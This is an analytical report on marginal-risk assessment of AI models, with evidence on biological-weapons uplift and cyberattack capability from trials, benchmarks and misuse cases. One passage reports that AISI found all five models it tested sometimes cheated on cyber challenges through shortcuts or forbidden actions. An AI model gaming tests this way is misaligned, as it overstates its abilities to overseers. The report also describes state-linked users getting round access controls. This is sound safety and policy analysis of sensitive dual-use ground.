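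In a July report required by Biden's executive order, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open weights but not restricting them for the time being. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or less capable models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

These conditions help determine whether open models need stricter rules than closed ones, which was the agency's question, but not whether a model is dangerous. If open and closed models helped an attacker equally, the risk would fail the first condition, however large it was. NTIA warned against using the method to justify distributing an unsafe model on the grounds that equally unsafe ones exist. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for holding a model back may emerge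 only after its release.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a person trying some harmful task succeeds 4.4 per cent of the time with a new model (an invented figure). The uplift depends on what that person would otherwise have used.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Uplift from the new model | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet, without language models | 1% | 4.4-fold | How much language models have changed in total |
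| The developer's earlier model | 3% | About 1.5-fold | What replacing the old model changes |
| The best open-weight model | 4% | 1.1-fold | What one more release changes |

A developer could truthfully publish any of these results. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. A "pre-AI" baseline includes only the technology available in, say, 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a post-AI baseline in its definition of marginal risk, comparing a model with existing models as well as other technologies.

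A pre-AI baseline better shows how much the danger has grown. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from several types of attacker without any help from AI, then the risk if all of them use it fully. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), bases such starting estimates on historical frequencies and past incidents, and has experts review them. This baseline is becoming harder to reproduce in a trial because ordinary search engines now show answers written by language models, so researchers who want a control group without AI must take care to block it.

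For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the best open-weight model already available is a more relevant baseline than a search engine. OpenAI made this comparison in August 2025 for its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. The model therefore added little over its open rivals on this test, though a comparison with a search engine might have raised more concern. OpenAI itself concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

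A baseline can also include models that do not exist yet. If a company expects its competitors to release a dangerous model next month, it can argue that releasing its own will make little difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that every company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Ten small steps

Each version in GPT-2's staged release looked like a small addition to the last, and this problem grows with the number of releases. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 per cent relative to the model before it. No single release looks dangerous, but after ten the chance has risen by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Each of the twenty experts in the earlier example would go from a 10 per cent chance of success to 26 per cent, and the expected number of successes would rise from 2.0 to 5.2. A developer releasing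 three models a year would reach that point in a little over three years, and several developers building on each other's progress would reach it sooner.

Trials would probably miss every one of these steps. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group. To detect the whole rise from 10 to 26 per cent, they would need only about 90 in each group. A moving baseline therefore hides the total rise, because each reviewer looks only at the latest step, and that step is too small to measure.

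The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies open weights as the greatest concern, because nobody can recall them if the total risk turns out to be too high. It rejects judging each open-weight release only against the previous one.

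The increases in risk from one model to the next will not necessarily keep compounding. A model may stop adding anything once the remaining obstacle is a shortage of materials, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences can keep the added risk low while models improve. But a developer would have to check separately whether either has happened, because a comparison with last year's model does not test for them.

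The obvious remedy is to also keep a fixed baseline and report the total rise in risk from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep" but worries that a fixed one could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. That is a reason to hesitate before holding one company alone to a fixed limit, but it doesn't justify leaving the total unmeasured.

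### What a model can do, or what it adds

CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) argues for judging the risk from Chinese models in absolute terms. American officials often assess these models by how far they trail American ones. CNAS argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States "regardless of whether an American system is better". It also argues that rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

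CNAS criticizes talk of an AI race more than the concept of marginal risk, and its approach and a marginal-risk assessment can reach the same conclusion on its main example. Attackers may not have access to the best American model, so a Chinese model that trails it could still be the strongest one they can download, and its marginal risk would then be high too. The two approaches reach different conclusions when an equally capable model is already freely available.

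In that case, a developer that withholds its model loses the benefits of publishing without leaving attackers any worse equipped. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the added risk as minimal if a model only copies abilities that are cheap and available elsewhere, and recommends lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. It also says most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* offers some further support for lighter checks, since the risks of older abilities are increasingly well understood, while those of the newest may be unfamiliar.

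Developers have applied similar reasoning to their safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging added risk. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards had to stay stronger than the rival's. Williams and colleagues say that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

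They also list what must be true for a second dangerous model to add nothing:

- Attackers know about the first model and what it can do.
- They can switch to it easily, without needing hardware or skills they lack.
- The two models together are no more useful than either alone.

The last of these is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. The developer must also judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and it often has trouble assessing even its own. The claim that "it is already available" therefore needs evidence, and the company making it usually gains if people believe it.

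Even when a developer is right that its model adds little to the risk that already exists, the same argument can excuse every developer at once. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed in turn at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a similar complaint. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, and objects less to individual decisions than to a policy that makes such decisions normal.

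Much of the dispute can be resolved by specifying who is deciding. A single developer cannot withdraw a rival's model, so it can reasonably ask how much risk its own release would add. A government can make rules for all releases, so it has to ask how much risk they create together. That total is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little historical data. CNAS's own measure is of capability, so it captures the hazard rather than the risk. Until a better measure exists, the total uplift since a fixed date is a usable substitute, and developers could report it alongside the marginal figure.

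### Beam and Kimi K3

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection applied this approach to Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with people who had no scientific background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours and no other source of help. Their task was to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80 per cent of the score. The rest depended on how far the plan got through the necessary sequence of steps.

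| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants scoring zero | 9 | 8 |

The Kimi K3 group's mean score was more than sixteen times the comparison group's. Almost all of that difference comes from one person, who scored 56. Without that person, the group's mean would be about 1.1. Reflection reports the outlier and says the result is not statistically significant. It adds that the trial covered a single virus and could not measure laboratory skill, access to materials or whether any plan would work. The company treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several and concluded only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

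The zeros give that conclusion some support. A score cannot go below zero, so a participant who scored zero with a model cannot have gained anything from it on this measure. But a typical success rate of one in ten among such novices would be alarming, and groups of ten are too small to rule out that rate for Beam. Even if a quarter of them could produce a good plan with Beam, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the ten did. The trial also cannot show whether the score of 56 was due to Kimi K3, because no group worked without a model.

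Reflection gave Beam a "Limited" rating for biological weapons, meaning it makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection's other tests are consistent with that. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 open models, but four others were within about one point. Beam's score was also about twice the 31 per cent baseline for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields, but the rating reflects only the comparison with other models. Ten more participants with a search engine and no model would have given the trial at least a rough measure of what a novice gains from having any of these models.

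## Evidence on biological weapons

Reflection's trial of Beam went no further than written plans, and most research on language models and biological weapons also involves no laboratory work. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure something safer and infer the rest. Some studies test what models know, some compare the plans that people write with and without a model, and a few have beginners do laboratory work with harmless materials. In September 2026 Anthropic also published five cases in which working scientists had used its models for worrying research.

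### Tests of knowledge

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology and includes images, experts average 22 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 57 per cent, according to Mythos Preview's system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, found that one unreleased model outperformed all the experts in the comparison. Virologists at work can ask a colleague or repeat an experiment, and rarely have to answer questions from across the whole field, so the low human score does not mean the experts are incompetent.

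Other tests measure whether models can apply their knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming. Biologists with doctorates or similar experience had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in all. When the models did not refuse, they beat the median expert on all three tasks. The experts averaged 20 to 33 per cent, partly because of programming mistakes, so the comparison reflects ability in coding as much as in biology. The models did best on well-documented methods and worst when they had to devise one. In three further experiments, a laboratory robot ran instructions that an older OpenAI model had written for a routine procedure, and the procedure worked each time.

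Specialist biology software normally takes an expert to operate. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could take the expert's place. Many scored around 80 per cent at picking a suitable program for a stated function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could operate two such programs, though not reliably, and giving them more biological detail did not always help. The closed models often refused.

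Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. A high score on a biology benchmark supports the claim that a model has expert knowledge. It does not establish that a malicious person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the physical work. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work, but current models rarely score low. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent progress is concentrated in the difficult questions, which they think are relevant to real-world risk.

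### Plans written with a model's help

Two early studies of planning, both from January 2024, found little effect. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 experts, students and novices plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were; scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The models were public versions, and their refusals hindered the participants.

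OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The model is now long out of date, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could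 give.

Better models explain some of the change since 2024, but the tasks also differed. Language models are better suited to problems with a right answer than to open-ended plans, where one bad choice can ruin the rest.

Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview was closer to that kind of planning. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published procedure with a virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

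| Model | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six more people who worked with the internet alone. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical failures. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, although it had the newer model. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three, but the reversal also shows how much chance can affect results in groups of ten.

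None of the protocols would have worked as written, since a single critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail. The trend is still concerning because a protocol with no critical failures becomes more likely as the average number of failures falls. Assuming for simplicity that each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others, the chance of a protocol with none would be about 0.03 per cent at the Opus 4.6 average, 0.7 per cent at the Mythos Preview average, and 15 per cent at an average of 1.8 failures, the threshold below which Anthropic considers a result notable.

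In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. In some cases the model had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. Specialists could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. More than a dozen of them rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

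Several of the specialists thought the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. The warning applies even more to novices, who have no field of expertise in which they could spot the model's errors.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked,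 and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory technique. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked out their own methods and chose materials from a stocked inventory. Their five tasks used harmless materials to model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

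| Result | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Core sequence, estimated from all the tasks together | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated in the same way | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but only nine people completed the core sequence, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, and the interval around that ratio is wide because so few people succeeded. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6 per cent, the rate with a model could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

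The team had planned for much higher success rates than it saw, about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rate it saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect if models doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if they tripled the odds.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. (The interval for the core sequence also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence, since that interval concerns the whole sequence rather than a single typical task.) A fivefold gain from these models is very unlikely, but the results are consistent with a 1.5-fold or twofold gain, or with no gain.

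Other measures favour the models a little more. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model group succeeded; the exception was completing the DNA assembly. Progress through the steps matters if an attacker has more than eight weeks, since someone who has reached a late step may finish eventually. The model group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended regularly, 80 per cent of the model group succeeded at that task, against 63 per cent of the other group, a statistically significant difference.

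Participants with and without access to the models named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the model group became less confident that the models were helping, while the group without models became more confident that a model would have helped them.

The trial does not measure how many novices could make a weapon. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, whereas Active Site provided both, and would have to combine steps that the participants practised separately. But an attacker could also study at home, work with other people and use a newer model. A smaller experiment by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025, with ten novices and a different laboratory task, also found a slight but not statistically significant advantage with a language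 model.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If it is the main obstacle to making a weapon, better models will help novices little, because models mostly supply explanations. The Active Site trial at first seemed to support this view. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for the DNA assembly task, the trial counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the rest seemed to have failed at the practical lab work.

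Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gave a different explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work and another four used an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a workable approach. The 12 successes were 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. The models had frequently given wrong advice about these choices, which involve no manual skill.

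The hands-on obstacle was evidently smaller than it had looked, but 17 people with a workable approach still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. People who chose well may also have been more careful workers, so their 41 per cent success rate may be too optimistic for the rest. If that rate did hold for all 60, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a sizeable increase, but they would still have had to complete the other two tasks in the core sequence.

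The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, not on what novices did with it.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500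 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year, including teenagers, take part in a competition to engineer biological systems.

In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected novices to struggle because the task involves sterile technique and judgement by eye.

The same trial is also the best evidence for the other side. After up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, 94 per cent of participants had not completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills are easier to learn from demonstration than from text, which would explain why YouTube was popular with participants. Similarly, Anthropic says of its planning trial that a significant gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult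 even for experts. The degree figures show only that people can learn these skills from teachers, whom the trial's participants did not have.

Jia and colleagues are right that a skill which takes a few weeks to learn is a poor defence against a patient attacker. It is harder to tell whether basic skills are enough, or whether problems usually arise that take experience to fix. If they do, current models may not make up for a novice's lack of experience. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice,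 unlike an experienced scientist, would not know which hint to give.

### Trials with trained people

That difference suggests that trained people may get more from a model than beginners do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that the Active Site trial directly addressed only the fear that a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. It is much harder to test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new. Experts are harder to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define than success with an established procedure. Such a study would also need stricter oversight, since the research itself could be dangerous.

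Much of the evidence about trained people comes from written tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. The company also found a clear advantage over the internet in a later trial with Mythos Preview. Some evidence also comes from laboratory work. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5's suggestions had improved a standard, harmless laboratory procedure when trained staff tried them. This result is relevant to how a capable laboratory might use a model, but the test did not compare people with and without one.

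The missing evidence affects decisions about current models. Anthropic already treats several of them, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It still has to judge whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined how it made that judgement for Mythos 5.1 and urged it to run more evaluations with human participants, develop new ones with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. These requests are sensible, because further evidence that novices struggle with basic lab work would be of little use in judging how much a model could help experts, such as those at a national laboratory.

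### Five cases from Claude's users

The documented cases of actual use also involve trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases that the company investigated. All the users reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, and all disguised their location.

| Research | Claude's part | Response of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
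| Altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Later edited papers from the project | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped for weeks with planning, data analysis and writing | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses of the smallpox family evade the immune system | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
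| A collection of animal venoms, and software to optimise them | Helped to build both | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

None of this proves that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and each project could have a medical use. The smallpox-family proposal was about weakening a virus, and the venom project was a search for painkillers and antidepressants. More troubling, a military institute was to carry out the work on the mosquito-borne virus, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

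The disguised access is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, since a scientist in an excluded country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything. But a stated medical purpose does not prove that the work is harmless, because a researcher may describe a project honestly and still be wrong about what it is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive.

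Other accounts describe the cases as more clear-cut than Anthropic does. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, as calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, described "an incredibly nuanced situation" in which nobody says they want to kill. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, so outsiders cannot check which description is more accurate.

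The cases are better evidence about access. The operator of the platform used for the mosquito-borne virus project returned within days after Anthropic banned the accounts behind it. The operator also used Claude to write much of the code for a system that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic's filters worked well against their intended targets, which were known weapons that a novice might try to copy. They mostly did not block the venom and toxin projects, because blocking such research would also block the search for new drugs.

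The evidence on uplift is limited. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited help, most of it clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but it doesn't show that the experiments would work. Anthropic chose the five cases as notable examples, and none involved its most capable models. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely get round its controls for dual-use research, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude.

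## Evidence on cyberattacks

Researchers can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by letting it attempt one, whereas those who study biological weapons have to infer the danger from written plans and harmless laboratory work. Breaking into a network consists of reading code, typing commands and acting on the results, all of which an agent can do, so a test needs no volunteers, materials or manual skill. It can also run on an isolated network, where the model cannot damage real systems.

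Testers can also check the result automatically. They typically hide a string of characters, called a flag, on the target machine, and a program compares it with the string the model submits. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI suits attackers for the same reason. He argues that an exploit either works or doesn't, which is the kind of signal automated tools handle well, whereas defensive work often has no clear test of success (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

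Public discussion of AI and hacking tends to merge three claims: that models find flaws in software, that they can carry out whole attacks, and that attackers who use them cause more damage than before. By December 2026, the evidence that models find flaws was very strong. The evidence that they can carry out whole attacks was strong for unmonitored networks and weaker for defended ones. Evidence of greater damage had only begun to appear.

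### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the program's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

Language models were finding zero-days well before the alarm of 2026. Meserole (2026) gave a US congressional committee several examples in *The AI Security Landscape*. In a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source software using models that are now several generations old, and Google's agent Big Sleep found about 20 more that summer.

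The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach the flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally, succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Because a model's score can shift by a few points between comparisons, this gap is little evidence that either model is better.

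The automatic check confirms that a model obtained the flag, but not how. AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests and found that all five models it examined had sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. An unexpected shortcut may be a sign of skill, since a real attacker is not bound by the test's rules. But a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test would not work elsewhere, and counting such runs as successes overstates what the model can do.

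Tests on real products avoid part of this problem, because nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run such a test, called FrontierCyber, on current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
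| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Human judgement of difficulty is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do, which is a reason to distrust predictions that some kind of target is safe for now.

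GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during testing. One, in a widely used database program, would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs the code in web pages. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers for that test, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser. Irregular has withheld the technical details while the developers prepare fixes, so outsiders cannot yet check these findings.

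Software makers' patches are better evidence, because programmers write patches only for real flaws. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in its core in one month. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". The totals include flaws that people found without AI, and they do not show how many were serious.

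Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, told the same congressional committee in June 2026 that a criminal group had used a model to help find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. The group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google and the software's maker arranged a patch first. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) describes this as the only confirmed case Google had seen, though Joyce expected that other such exploits were already in use. She also said that attackers do not need the newest models for this work, because they can get results from weaker ones by building good software around them.

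The flaws that caused most alarm in 2026 were in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

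By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins confirm that attackers could use the flaws. Attackers may have been slower than people feared, or emergency fixes and site closures may have left them too few targets, so the quiet week does not show that these precautions were unnecessary.

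### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tracks progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old and new models. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

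In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's tests of general software work imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

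Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, progress from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks would take almost two years. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. But six tasks are very few, and experts had timed only some of them. The longest takes 12 hours, so the test could not measure how far the model's ability extended beyond that. AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

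Meserole disputes that there was a jump. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers fund, and he points to a software engineering test on which researchers had forecast a top score of 87 per cent for early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent, which he considers only slightly above the forecast. But a jump is hard to detect when scores are already close to the maximum of 100 per cent, and going from 87 to 93 removes almost half of the remaining failures. Meserole is right that the direction of progress should not have surprised anyone, but AISI's evidence about its speed is more relevant because it comes from tests of hacking.

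Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, and in July 2026 AISI reported that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this trend could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jump in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap holds, by about the end of 2026 anyone will be able to download a model that can hack as well as Mythos Preview but lacks the safeguards that Mythos Preview's maker can apply.

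### Whole attacks on simulated networks

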